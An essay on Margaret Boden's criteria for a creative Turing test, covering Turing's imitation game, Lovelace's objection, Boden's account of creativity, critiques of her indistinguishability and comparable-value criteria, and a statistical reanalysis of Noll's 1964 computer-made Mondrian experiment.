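# Boden's criteria for a creative Turing test

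## Turing's test and Boden's account of creativity

In 2010 the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden proposed a version of the Turing test for art. A program passes if people cannot tell its work from a human's, or if they see its work as having as much aesthetic value as a human's, or both. The proposal draws on Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that a question-and-answer game could replace the question of whether machines think, and on the account of creativity that Boden first published in 1990.

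### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question of whether machines can think, then replaced it with a game. Answering the original question would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those came from ordinary usage, an opinion poll would settle the matter, which Turing thought absurd. Later in the paper he called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

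In Turing's game, an interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer and the woman tries to help. Their answers are typewritten so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* restates the game in a simpler form, in which the interrogator faces one person and one machine and has to say which is the person.

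The interrogator in this game is active. He or she knows that one of the two is a machine, chooses the questions, and can follow up an answer that sounds wrong. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame. The imagined witness declines the sonnet, takes about thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong, and finds the checkmate. (Turing expected a machine built for the game to make deliberate slips in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would expose it.)

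Turing gave two main reasons for preferring the game to the question it replaced. It separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, so the machine doesn't need artificial skin, and it allows questions about almost any field of human activity. He also conceded that the game might be unfair to machines, which could think very differently from us and so fail to pass for a person. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine does well. Failing the game therefore shows little about whether a machine can think, though passing still counts in its favour.

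Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making a correct identification after five minutes of questioning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing set these numbers only for his forecast, and the test itself can use a different length of questioning and a different rate of correct answers. People often treat his numbers as the pass mark.

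Turing's paper discusses art in response to an objection. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, on the strictest reading of this view, the only way to find out whether a machine thinks would be to be the machine. By the same standard, no one could know that another person thinks, so in practice we adopt the "polite convention" that everyone thinks.

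Turing then imagined an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet beginning with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it would not scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick probably would not mind the comparison, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. All the evidence in this scene comes from the machine's defence of the poem, which someone reading only the sonnet would not see.

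### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

Turing also took up an objection that was already a century old. In the 1830s the mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished. Ada Lovelace published notes on it in 1843, which the website Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces. To guard her readers against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do, she wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

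Later writers tend to remember that second sentence as saying that a machine can do *only* what we order, but Turing noted that she did not use the word "only". Adding it turns a description of what the machine can do into a limit, although her remark about originating nothing sets a limit by itself.

Turing answered Lovelace's objection in several ways. He said that she had no evidence that a machine could originate anything, but that it did not follow that none could. When considering the complaint that a machine never does anything really new, he asked who could be sure that their own original work had not simply grown out of what they had been taught. He thought the strongest version of the objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise, but he reported that machines surprised him "with great frequency", because he did his calculations hurriedly, or skipped them, and then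 found that the machine did something else. People who deny that machines can surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once, which is false, as any mathematician who has laboured over a proof can confirm.

This is a good argument against the idea that whoever writes the instructions must already know the result, but it gives less support to the claim that the machine originated anything. Turing's own example was a wrong guess about a voltage, and a surprise of that sort reflects the guesser's carelessness. He expected a critic to say that the surprise comes from a creative mental act in the person surprised and does the machine no credit. He replied that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when a man or a book is the cause, and he left the point there because it led back to the argument about consciousness.

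Turing challenges Lovelace's claim more strongly when he discusses learning machines. If engineers build a simple machine and then teach it, the teacher will often know little about what is going on inside it. It is then odd to say that the machine does only what its makers know how to order it to do.

### New, surprising and valuable

Boden (1936–2025) trained in medicine, philosophy and psychology. She worked at Sussex from 1965, according to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025), and became the founding dean of cognitive and computing studies there. In *The Creative Mind*, the second edition of her 1990 book, Boden (2004) defined creativity as a capacity for producing thoughts or objects that are "new, surprising and valuable". The definition covers recipes, jokes and vacuum cleaners as well as poems and scientific theories. She considered creativity an aspect of ordinary intelligence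 that everyone has to some degree, so the useful question about an idea is how creative it is and in what way.

Boden distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others have had it before. It is H-creative (H for historical) if, so far as we know, nobody in human history has had it before. Every H-creative idea is therefore also P-creative. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's remark is not H-creative, because Shakespeare made the comparison first, but Boden would call it truly imaginative.

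Boden added that we might reasonably withhold the credit if an adult had been talking round the subject and had fed the girl one or more of the key ideas. The girl's words would be the same either way, so they can't show what was in her head beforehand, which determines whether they are P-creative. H-creativity is easier to check from outside because a historian can look for earlier examples, but this checks only the "new" part of the definition.

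"Valuable" is the loosest of the three terms. Boden said that nobody could count its meanings. Aesthetic values are hard to put into words, change with time, and are disputed between groups, so many disagreements about whether something is creative are really about whether it is good. Boden did not always include "surprising" in her definition. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) defined creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable.

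### Three kinds of creativity

Surprise is important in the 2004 version. Boden distinguished three kinds of surprise and matched each to a way of producing ideas.

*Combinational creativity* puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. The result surprises because it is improbable, as when an outsider wins a horse race. William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump is an example. An intelligible link between the two ideas has to make the combination illuminating or funny, otherwise it is just a random pairing.

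*Exploratory creativity* takes place inside what Boden called a conceptual space, a structured style of thought such as tonal harmony, the sonnet or a branch of chemistry. Mostly unspoken rules define the space, and anything that follows them fits the style. A street artist explores the space by finding, for example, that an established way of sketching can also catch the hint of a smile. This surprises us because we had not realised that the style allowed it. Boden held that professional artists and scientists spend nearly all their time on such work, and she did not look down on it.

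*Transformational creativity* changes the space itself, so that people can think things the old rules excluded. Chemists once assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé changed this basic rule of the space by proposing that benzene was a ring, and the change opened up the whole of aromatic chemistry. Such an idea is surprising because it had seemed impossible.

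In *What is the difference between real creativity and mere novelty?*, the AI researcher Alan Bundy (1994) argued that the border between exploring and transforming a conceptual space depends on which space one considers. Rules define a conceptual space, but one can treat those rules as data and write further rules that modify them, for instance by deleting an axiom from a mathematical theory or adding a new one. Changing the original space is then the same activity as generating something inside a larger space of possible rule sets. Such changes are also easy to make and mostly worthless, so changing the rules cannot be enough for real creativity.

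Boden answered a later version of this argument by saying that exploration leaves all the starting rules unchanged, while transformation alters some. But she granted that the line between them is not clear-cut. Any change to a rule, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, and somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Bundy's point still holds to the extent that calling a work transformational partly expresses a view about which rules of a style matter.

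In 2009 Boden ranked combination as the hardest of the three kinds for computers, contrary to what most people assume. A program can pair ideas endlessly, but recognising which pairs have a point takes the general knowledge that an adult builds up over a lifetime. Her best example was JAPE, a program that made punning riddles from fixed templates and a network of more than 30,000 linked items, and whose answers included "a bizarre bazaar" for a strange market. Programs had done much better at exploration, provided that someone could state the rules of the style clearly enough to program them. For transformation she pointed to evolutionary programs, which make random changes to their own rules. Selecting the best results was difficult because nobody could state aesthetic values precisely enough for the program to apply, so a person usually had to choose. Large language models have since changed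 the judgement about combination, because they learn much general knowledge from text without anyone having to write it down.

### The four Lovelace questions

Boden thought that people who quote Lovelace against creative computers run several questions together. She quoted the sentence with "only" added in square brackets, agreed that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, and denied that this settles much. In *The Creative Mind* she separated four questions, which she named after Lovelace:

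1. Can ideas from computing help us understand how human creativity is possible? *Yes.*
2. Could computers, now or later, do things that at least appear to be creative? *A guarded yes.*
3. Could a computer appear to recognise creativity, for example in a human poet's work? *A guarded yes.*
4. Could a computer really be creative, as opposed to producing work whose originality is all the programmer's? *Probably no.*

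The word "guarded" comes from the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, in a commentary published alongside Bundy's in 1994. Boden answered "Yes" to each of the first three questions, then added qualifications. She said that some existing programs arguably appeared creative, but none indisputably did. She also accepted that a machine might in principle discuss a sonnet as Turing's witness does, but doubted that anyone would ever build one. Language models now routinely hold such conversations.

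Boden treated her fourth question as a matter of metaphysics and morals, and the other three as matters of scientific fact and theory. Answering yes to the fourth would partly mean deciding to give a machine the kind of respect we give to people. In 2009 she called it a philosophical question that was "currently unanswerable". In her 2010 essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, she let her readers assume that computers cannot really be creative and asked whether they can appear so. Even that question is not purely factual in her account, because creativity includes value and people disagree about value. She therefore expected them to keep disagreeing about whether a computer even appeared creative.

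Bringsjord doubted that Boden's questions are as separate as she wanted. If the answer to the fourth is no because running a program only moves symbols about and never produces understanding, then it is hard to see why writing such programs should tell us much about how *Hamlet* came to be, and a confident yes to the first question is harder to justify. This is a fair challenge to Boden's main project, which was to explain human creativity, but it does not undermine her distinction between appearing creative and being creative. Bringsjord himself answered "Yes, obviously!" to whether computers could appear creative and no to whether they could be creative.

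## Boden's two criteria and what they leave out

Boden's proposal began as a talk at a symposium on Turing's game, held at the University of Reading on 12 October 2008. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges question conversational programs, took place the same day. According to Andrew (2009), in *AISB Symposium on the Turing Test*, Boden acknowledged that artists use computers as tools, but she concentrated on art that would be impossible without a computer and that exhibitors had accepted for display beside handmade work. She also described a program that composed in the style of a given composer, and said that experts accepted its output as genuine. These are different standards of success, because only the second requires the judge to be mistaken about the work's origin.

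The conversational programs did less well that day. Bishop reported in *The Imitation Game*, an introduction to the journal issue that carried Boden's article, that the best of them deceived its judges 25 per cent of the time after about two and a half minutes of conversation. Turing's forecast implied a deception rate of 30 per cent.

Boden (2010), in *The Turing test and artistic creativity*, set out two criteria for an "artistic" program to pass the test. Its artwork must be "indistinguishable from one produced by a human being" (the indistinguishability criterion) "and/or" be "seen as having as much aesthetic value as one produced by a human being" (the comparable-value criterion). She concluded that programs had already passed "behaviourally", if only occasionally, and "at a world class level". The drawing program AARON and the composing program Emmy, whose works did not interact with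 their audience, had passed "in a relatively strong form".

"Behaviourally" limits the claim to what the programs produce and leaves open what goes on inside them. Bishop notes that some commentators hint at a strong version of Turing's game, with the best interrogator humanity can offer, an open-ended conversation and full indistinguishability. A picture can't hold a conversation, so Boden's "relatively strong" has to mean strong for an output-level test, which is based only on finished works.

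### What the "and/or" allows

In logic, "and/or" is an inclusive "or": meeting one criterion is enough, and meeting both does no harm. Later writers have not all kept hold of this. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, calls the criteria alternatives. Manovich and Arielli (2022), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, quote them as an example of the common view that a program passes when we cannot tell its works from human ones, which covers only half of Boden's definition. The choice of reading decides which works pass:

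| The work | If it must meet both criteria | If either is enough | If only indistinguishability counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges can't tell it from human work and value it as highly | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Judges can't tell it from human work but value it less | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Judges can tell that a machine made it but value it as highly | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Judges can tell that a machine made it and value it less | Fails | Fails | Fails |

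A forgettable tune that listeners take for the work of a minor human composer belongs in the second row, and it passes under Boden's wording. The third row holds work that people admire but would never take for handmade, such as a projection that responds to its audience's movements. Boden chose such art forms for her talk because they were impossible without a computer. They would fail if the test required indistinguishability, with or without the other criterion, which is probably why she needed the "or". The "or" also lets a program pass even when everyone knows it is a program.

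A work can belong in the second row, indistinguishable from human work but valued less, because "indistinguishable" concerns where the work came from. Listeners may hear that one tune is better than another without knowing which of them a machine composed.

People may also change their opinion of a work when they learn that a machine made it. Pease and Colton, in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, report that Boden mentioned critics who admired a work and then took back their praise on learning this. The work met the indistinguishability criterion, but whether it met the comparable-value criterion depends on whether one asks the critics before or after they find out.

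### Indistinguishable from what, and to whom

Boden's wording compares the program with "a human being", but people vary widely in how well they can draw or compose. Under a literal reading, a program passes if its drawings look like those of an untalented adult. Pease and Colton say that Boden discussed both mediocre work, such as a student's exercises in a given style, and world-class work, so a pass means little unless we know which kind the program's work was compared with.

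Manovich adds that artists now routinely use software that selects, retouches and rearranges material for them, and asks whether a program should have to match an artist of the nineteenth, twentieth or twenty-first century. If the human competitor also uses such software, a judge who spots signs of a computer learns very little about which of the two made the work.

Whether a program meets the indistinguishability criterion also depends on the judges, and the criterion doesn't specify who they should be. The program CHORAL harmonised hymn tunes in the style of J. S. Bach. Colton and Wiggins, in *Computational Creativity*, say that only experts could reliably tell its harmonisations from Bach's, often because the program's versions were too quirkily Bach-like. CHORAL therefore meets the criterion with an ordinary audience but not with a panel of Bach scholars.

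A program can also satisfy judges through features that have little to do with art. Pease and Colton give the example of random wobbles that make a computer's line look hand-drawn. They cite the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who suspected that such wobbles were a large part of why people credited AARON with artistic insight.

### Who has to see the value

The comparable-value criterion requires only that a work be "seen as" having aesthetic value. This fits Boden's view that aesthetic values change over time and differ between groups. It also means researchers can investigate whether a work meets the criterion by asking people about it or watching how they treat it. But the criterion doesn't specify who must see the work as having value.

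Boden relied mostly on how the art world and the public had received the works. She wrote that if exhibition alongside Mark Rothko in an anniversary celebration did not count as passing, "then I do not know what would". Gajewska instead asked students to rate on a five-point scale how much they liked each picture, which is a different kind of evidence. A gallery may show a work because it is the first of its kind, even if nobody there thinks it is as good as a Rothko, and a student may like a picture without thinking it is good art.

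Manovich finds none of the possible judges satisfactory. Reputations in contemporary art depend partly on influential galleries and on fashion, prizes often charge an entry fee, and scholars have repeatedly changed their minds about which works of the past are great. As for internet votes, computer scientists analysed the scores that photographers gave one another's pictures on specialist websites and found that voters largely agreed about the best and worst pictures but disagreed about those in between. Much competent but unremarkable work, whether made by humans or machines, falls in that middle range, where the verdict on whether two works have equal value will depend heavily on who votes.

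One influential person may be enough to persuade people that a work is good. Colton, Cook and colleagues argue in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops* that when Nicholas Serota, the long-time director of the Tate galleries, calls a piece a great work of art, it becomes one, at least for a time. Serota could be wrong, so this is hard to accept as an account of what makes art good, but it is quite plausible as an account of what makes people *see* a work as good, which is all Boden's criterion requires.

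The result also depends on whether the judges know which works came from a machine. If they don't, they may credit a machine's picture to an imagined person, even though a blind test seems a fair way to compare value. Colton and colleagues point out that people who know nothing about an artist tend to invent a life for them, usually a flattering one, and assume that the artist was creative. Telling the judges which works came from a machine has the opposite drawback, since some of them mark machine work down on principle.

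People don't judge even human art by the work alone. Pease and Colton cite a poetry reviewer who would have found a poem about childbirth rather mediocre if a mother had written it, and insightful if a man had. Colton and Wiggins observe that art dealers sell work partly on the artist's personality, history and methods. The comparable-value criterion therefore has two versions, one for judges who know who made the work and one for judges who don't, and Boden's wording permits both. A program that met the criterion with informed judges would have the better claim, because those judges could not have been admiring an imagined human artist.

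### Novelty and surprise

Boden defined creativity as producing things that are new, surprising and valuable. Her criteria for the test include value but leave out novelty and surprise. They also include indistinguishability from human work, which isn't part of her definition, and most human work isn't especially creative.

Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, distinguishes three properties of a program's output. Typicality is how far an item is an example of the intended kind, such as a poem. Quality is how good an example it is. Novelty is how much it differs from existing examples. Boden's comparable-value criterion corresponds to quality. Her indistinguishability criterion comes closest to typicality but is stricter, since an obviously machine-made poem can still be a poem. Neither criterion corresponds to novelty.

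Requiring a machine's work to be indistinguishable from a human's can count against novelty. Ritchie notes that people may find a very novel item less typical of its kind, and a judge who meets something unlike any human work they know has some reason to guess that a machine made it. This would most affect transformational creativity, in which somebody changes the rules of a style. Pease and Colton conclude that Turing-style tests encourage pastiche, the production of new works in an existing style. They point to photo filters that make a picture look remarkably Impressionist but that hardly anyone would call creative.

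There is some evidence on the other side from the music researchers Marcus Pearce and Geraint Wiggins, whose work Pease and Colton discuss. They played listeners a mixture of human and machine compositions, and the listeners identified machine pieces that were too strange or too predictable. A composing program therefore needs some novelty to escape detection. However, this test rewards variety within a style that the listeners already know, and they can recognise a predictable piece only by comparing it with music they have heard.

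Surprise is less straightforward, because not all good art needs much of it. Pachet and Roy (2015), in *(Manufac) Turing Tests for Music*, contrast flat, radio-friendly tunes with the surprising songs of Paul McCartney, and say that producing one kind is a fundamentally different problem from producing the other. A program that produced only flat tunes could meet both of Boden's criteria if it were compared with human songs of the same sort.

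### A machine that prints stored poems

A computer could meet both of Boden's criteria without writing anything. Suppose someone loads it with several hundred good, unpublished poems by human writers, and each time a reader presses a button, it prints one it has not printed before. Readers can't tell the poems from human work, and they value them as highly as other human poems of that standard, because people wrote them. Replacing "or" with "and" in the criteria would therefore not exclude the computer.

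Asking the readers about novelty and surprise would not help, because the poems are new to them and may well surprise them. A historian would not find an earlier copy in any library either. But P-creativity requires the idea to be new to whoever has it, and every poem was in the machine's store before anyone pressed the button. As with Boden's example of the girl who compares sleep to knitting, no one can tell from the words alone where they came from.

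Someone might object that Boden's test is about programs that *produce* artwork, and that printing a stored poem is not producing one. This is a fair reading of her wording, but then only the word "produce" excludes the machine, and neither criterion helps to decide whether a program has produced something in that sense. Somebody would have to find out what the program had stored.

Ritchie notes that Boden wants judgements of creativity to consider the underlying process, in both people and computers. Ritchie prefers to leave the process out, because we usually judge human creativity without knowing what went on in the artist's head. The observable facts can still include what went into the program as well as what came out, and anyone who compared the two would catch the poem machine at once. That comparison requires more information than an output-level test, but much less than a full explanation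 of how the program works.

Asking for more poems is a weaker remedy, because it would expose the poem machine only if the machine ran out of stored poems, and its builder could always add more. Pachet and Roy argue that a convincing test of a music program should use many of its pieces, to rule out programs that can only make small variations on one tune. They add that few people want to listen to hundreds of computer-generated pieces.

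Philosophers have raised a similar difficulty about Turing's own game, where cheating is much harder. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) examines the claim that a trivial program could pass by looking up each reply in a table. McDermott insists that the table be exhaustive, so it must hold a reply for every turn the conversation might take, whereas one stored poem is enough for an output-level test on a single work. McDermott also rules out a table that people made by acting out all the possible responses. A comparable rule would exclude the poem machine, since people wrote everything in it, but Boden's criteria contain no such rule.

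### Is it a Turing test?

In 2011 Pease and Colton, who both work in computational creativity (the branch of AI that tries to build creative programs), objected to Boden's use of Turing's name. Her judges cannot question the program, and her "or" lets a program pass without anyone mistaking its work for a person's. A program could therefore fail Turing's test and pass Boden's. They also complained that she had only anecdotes to show that anyone had failed to tell the works apart. (They attach this complaint to her "second criterion", but they describe it as the one closest to Turing's test, which is the first.)

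The objection about questioning is more serious. In Turing's imagined examination, the machine defends its sonnet under questioning, but Boden's test has no such step. Pease and Colton cite Hofstadter's argument that sufficiently deep questioning blurs the line between examining behaviour and examining the mechanisms behind it. If he is right, Boden's test omits the part of Turing's test most likely to catch the poem machine. Lecture notes for a 2010 music course on MIT OpenCourseWare call music tests that use only a program's output "toy tests", and say that the computer had won every one so far. Such tests are therefore of little use for telling programs apart.

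In Boden's defence, Turing's game is not simple to adapt to art. Pachet and Roy point out that there is no literal musical conversation, and that listeners share no body of musical knowledge comparable to the common sense Turing's interrogator could draw on. Although a painting cannot answer questions, its maker can take requests, so tests in which the judge sets the task restore some of the interaction that Boden left out.

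Pease and Colton's other main objection is that the criteria measure cultural impact, not creativity. They cite a computer-generated starfish that responded to visitors and that Boden counted as having passed. They thought it was beautiful, but people had conceived, designed, programmed and evaluated it, and the software itself did nothing that Pease and Colton would call imaginative. They still accepted the criteria as valid for assessing art-generating software and said that they "can certainly be valuable" for evaluating creative systems, as long as nobody takes a pass as evidence that the software was creative. Colton and Wiggins later made the same distinction between tests of the cultural value of a program's works and tests of how sophisticated its behaviour is, and suggested using the two together.

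Pease and Colton's case against the "or" is weaker than their case about questioning, because another of their arguments supports the "or". We can often tell a child's drawing from an adult's, or a Chinese percussionist's music from an African drummer's, and we do not call either less creative because of it. Pease and Colton say that machines deserve the same treatment. Loughran and O'Neill (2016), in *Generative Music Evaluation*, also ask why a composing program should have to sound human at all. If they are right, a program should pass when its work is widely admired, even if people can tell that a machine made it, and the test allows this only because of the "or". The "or" makes Boden's test less like Turing's and fairer to art that does not imitate people.

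Boden claimed less for a pass than the name "Turing test" suggests. In her article, she questioned the argument that computers cannot be creative and that computer art may therefore not exist, but she did not claim that her examples refuted it. Another of her articles, *Creativity in a Nutshell*, describes one aim of research as machine creativity, "or anyway, machine 'creativity'". A pass bears on her second Lovelace question, whether computers can appear creative, but leaves open the fourth, whether they really are. To answer the fourth by her own account of creativity, one would also have to know how the program arrived at its work and what it started from.

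## Noll's computer-made Mondrian of 1964

More than forty years before Boden published her criteria, the engineer A. Michael Noll ran an experiment at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey that came close to measuring both. As Noll (1966) described in *Human or Machine*, he showed 100 people a picture by the Dutch painter Piet Mondrian and a picture in the same style that he had made with a computer in 1964. He asked them which one the computer had made and which they preferred. Only 28 identified the computer's picture, and 59 preferred it.

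Noll's job was to study how people respond to technology, and he made computer pictures in the evenings for fun. In Noll and Bauman's interview *A. Michael Noll on When It All Started* (2025), he recalled that a manager had suggested making a computer version of a painting to see whether people could tell the difference. He needed a black-and-white painting, because colour was hard to produce on the machine, and somebody mentioned Mondrian.

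### How the program placed the bars

Mondrian's *Composition with Lines* (1917) consists of scattered short black bars, some vertical and some horizontal. Noll turned three observations about it into rules: its outline was a circle cropped at the top, bottom and sides, the bars near the top were shorter, and the bars' lengths and widths otherwise seemed random.

For each bar, the program picked a position inside a circle with a radius of 450 units, with every position equally likely. It made the bar vertical or horizontal with equal probability, and gave it a width of 7 to 10 plotted lines and a length of 10 to 60 points. If the bar fell inside a parabola at the top of the picture, the program shortened it by an amount that depended on its distance from the parabola's edge. Noll worked by trial and error until the overall effect was reasonably close to the painting.

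A formula calculated the pseudo-random numbers behind these choices, so they only looked patternless. The program did not account for how the bars looked together, whereas Noll thought that Mondrian had planned each bar's relationship to the others.

### The experiment and its results

Noll photocopied both pictures so that print quality would not give the answer away, and he alternated which one was labelled "A". Of his 100 subjects, 98 worked at Bell Labs, 69 had technical jobs, and few had any artistic training. Half stated their preference first, before anyone mentioned a computer. The other half began with the identification question, which told them that one picture was a Mondrian and the other a computer's drawing. Guessing between the two pictures would give 50 per cent correct answers, the chance level.

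| Group | People | Preferred the computer's picture | Identified it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 59% | 28% |
| Technical jobs | 69 | 59% | 35% |
| Non-technical jobs | 31 | 58% | 13% |
| Aged under 30 | 61 | 69% | 18% |
| Aged 30 or over | 39 | 44% | 44% |
| Liked abstract art | 34 | 76% | 26% |
| Indifferent to it | 46 | 52% | 26% |
| Disliked it | 20 | 45% | 35% |

Only 4 of the 31 people in non-technical jobs correctly identified the computer's picture. From their written reasons, Noll concluded that they expected a computer to produce something mechanical and orderly and associated randomness with human creativity. Mondrian's picture was more orderly, so most of them took it for the computer's.

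Noll overstated the statistical significance of the difference between the two job groups. He reported a chi-square value of 149.798, but the value cannot exceed 100 for a two-by-two table of 100 people. Recalculating from his percentages gives about 5, or about 4 with the correction he said he used for small tables. The difference is still significant at the 5 per cent level, but not at the 0.1 per cent level he claimed.

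### Fooling judges and being indistinguishable

If 100 judges guess, about 50 will be right, with a standard error of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. Only 28 of Noll's judges were right, which is more than four standard errors below 50 and very unlikely if they saw no difference between the two pictures. They could tell the pictures apart, but 72 of them named the wrong maker.

The computer's picture therefore fooled the judges even though it was distinguishable from human work. Two works are indistinguishable in origin when nothing the judges can see helps them work out who made which. Either verdict then has a 50 per cent chance, as *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) notes. Noll's judges had a useful clue but misread it because they were wrong about computers. If Noll had told another hundred people that the computer's picture was the less orderly one, most of them would probably have chosen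 correctly.

Noll also thought the two pictures could be told apart, and wrote that the computer's was clearly more random than the Mondrian. He expected that further programming could produce a pair nobody could tell apart, but thought an experiment with such a pair would not be "too revealing".

The picture fails Boden's indistinguishability criterion if judges must have no basis for telling it apart from the Mondrian, but passes easily if they only have to be unable to recognise the machine's work. Turing's forecast used the more lenient standard, since it set a maximum of 70 per cent for correct identifications and no minimum.

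Judges have since done worse than chance at telling chatbots from people, too. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges talk to a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the person. The judges picked GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate at which Noll's subjects were wrong. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argued that a machine should never do better than 50 per cent, and that if judges score below chance, the experimenters have made a mistake. They were objecting to an earlier experiment of this kind, in which judges identified the machine only 46 per cent of the time.

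That is too harsh on Noll. His procedure was sound, and his result reflects what his colleagues believed about computers. But Rahimov and colleagues are right that the ideal score is 50 per cent. A machine that people choose as the human 73 per cent of the time fools them more often than one they choose half the time, but it is also easier to distinguish from a person.

### Why a score near 50 per cent is not enough

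If 54 of Noll's 100 judges had been right, a standard test would have found no significant difference from guessing, because 54 is less than one standard error from 50. That would not show that the pictures were indistinguishable. The 90 per cent confidence interval would run from about 46 to 62 per cent, so the result would be compatible with pure guessing, but also with a population in which three people in five can spot the computer's work. If 510 judges out of 1,000 had been right, the interval would run from about 48 to 54 per cent, which leaves much less room for an undetected ability to tell the pictures apart.

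In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) describes how to support a claim that there is no meaningful difference. The researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything that large in either direction. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* explains that, with the usual 5 per cent threshold for each direction, the whole 90 per cent interval must lie inside the chosen limits. If the limits are 45 and 55 per cent, 510 out of 1,000 passes, but 54 out of 100 does not. An experiment of Noll's size could not have passed with those limits. Even with exactly 50 correct answers, the interval would have run from about 42 to 58 per cent, and getting it inside the limits would have taken at least 271 judges.

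More judges of the same kind would not remove every doubt. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, compare Turing's game to an experiment designed to detect nothing, which psychology students learn early on to avoid. One can always ask whether looking harder or differently would have changed the result, and the outcome depends heavily on how knowledgeable the judge is. Experimenters can decide in advance how small a difference is negligible, but that can't show that better judges would have missed the difference too.

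One partial remedy is to include something that the judges should be able to identify as machine-made. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) counts a chance-level score as a pass only if judges in the same experiment can identify ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Otherwise the judges may have been inattentive or too few. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that in Jones and Bergen's experiments, people chose ELIZA as the human only about 23 per cent of the time. They chose the language model LLaMa-3.1, with a persona, 56 per cent of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance. The LLaMa-3.1 result is more informative because judges could usually identify ELIZA by the same method. Noll included no crude computer picture for this purpose and did not need one, because a score of 28 already showed that his judges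 saw a difference.

An average can also hide differences between groups. If half the judges always recognised the machine's picture and the other half always chose the wrong one, the total would be 50 per cent even though every judge could tell the pictures apart. Noll's results may illustrate this, since 18 per cent of the people under 30 were right, compared with 17 of the 39 older people, or 44 per cent. If he had tested only the older group, he might have concluded that people were guessing.

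### Preference as a measure of value

Preferences need to be analysed in the same way. If 46 of the 100 people had preferred the computer's picture, the difference from an even split would not have been significant. But the 90 per cent interval for that share would have run from about 38 to 54 per cent, so a clear majority of similar people might still have preferred the Mondrian. The result would therefore not have shown that people valued the two pictures equally.

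Noll's actual figure of 59 is stronger. He called it significant at the 5 per cent level, which is true only of a one-sided test, which looks for a preference in a single direction. A test that allows for a preference either way gives a probability of about 9 per cent. The one-sided test is right for the comparable-value criterion, because Boden asks whether the machine's work has as much value as a human's, and a work that people value more should not fail. The 90 per cent interval runs from about 51 to 67 per cent, so most people like Noll's subjects would probably not have preferred the Mondrian.

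The whole majority came from people who liked abstract art, who chose the computer's picture by 26 to 8. Everyone else split 33 to 33. Noll suggested that people who liked abstract art were used to its randomness and so preferred the more random picture. Some of his subjects called the computer's picture "imaginative", and one found golden rectangles in it, although no rule in the program put them there.

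A preference between two photocopies is a narrow measure of aesthetic value, and Noll did not ask how good people thought the pictures were. The copies also did not reproduce the painting's size or Mondrian's brushwork, so people compared only the patterns. Noll acknowledged this, and added that people do not generally accept that a jury can determine artistic merit.

Noll was less careful about the effect of knowing that a computer was involved. He concluded that this knowledge had not biased people's preferences, because the preferences were the same whether people were first asked which picture they preferred or which one the computer had made. But most of the people who knew about the computer had the wrong picture in mind when they chose, so the experiment can't show how they would have valued the computer's picture if they had known which one it was. Noll also warned that artists, or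 people less used to technology, might have answered differently.

### A random procedure that does well

Noll's program did well on both of Boden's criteria, if fooling the judges is enough for the first. Few people would call the program creative. It calculated numbers within fixed limits and drew bars accordingly, and it never compared two arrangements and kept the better one. Unlike the machine that prints stored poems, though, the program did produce its arrangement, which nobody had drawn beforehand. If the program was not creative, meeting both criteria is not sufficient for creativity.

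Ventura's *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems* makes a similar argument against a more demanding set of criteria. Ventura imagined a program called RASTER that generates black-and-white dots at random, compares the result with a randomly chosen picture from the web, and starts again unless the two nearly match. Anything it eventually outputs is a recognisable scene. Ventura found that 15 of Ritchie's 18 criteria were redundant or did not apply, and that RASTER met the other three. One of these concerns novelty, which Ritchie measures against the examples that guided a program's construction. RASTER has no such examples, so all its output counts as new.

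Ventura's answer to whether RASTER is creative was "a definite no", and he proposed adding an efficiency requirement because the program would throw away an enormous number of attempts. This requirement would exclude RASTER but not Noll's program, which placed its bars without searching.

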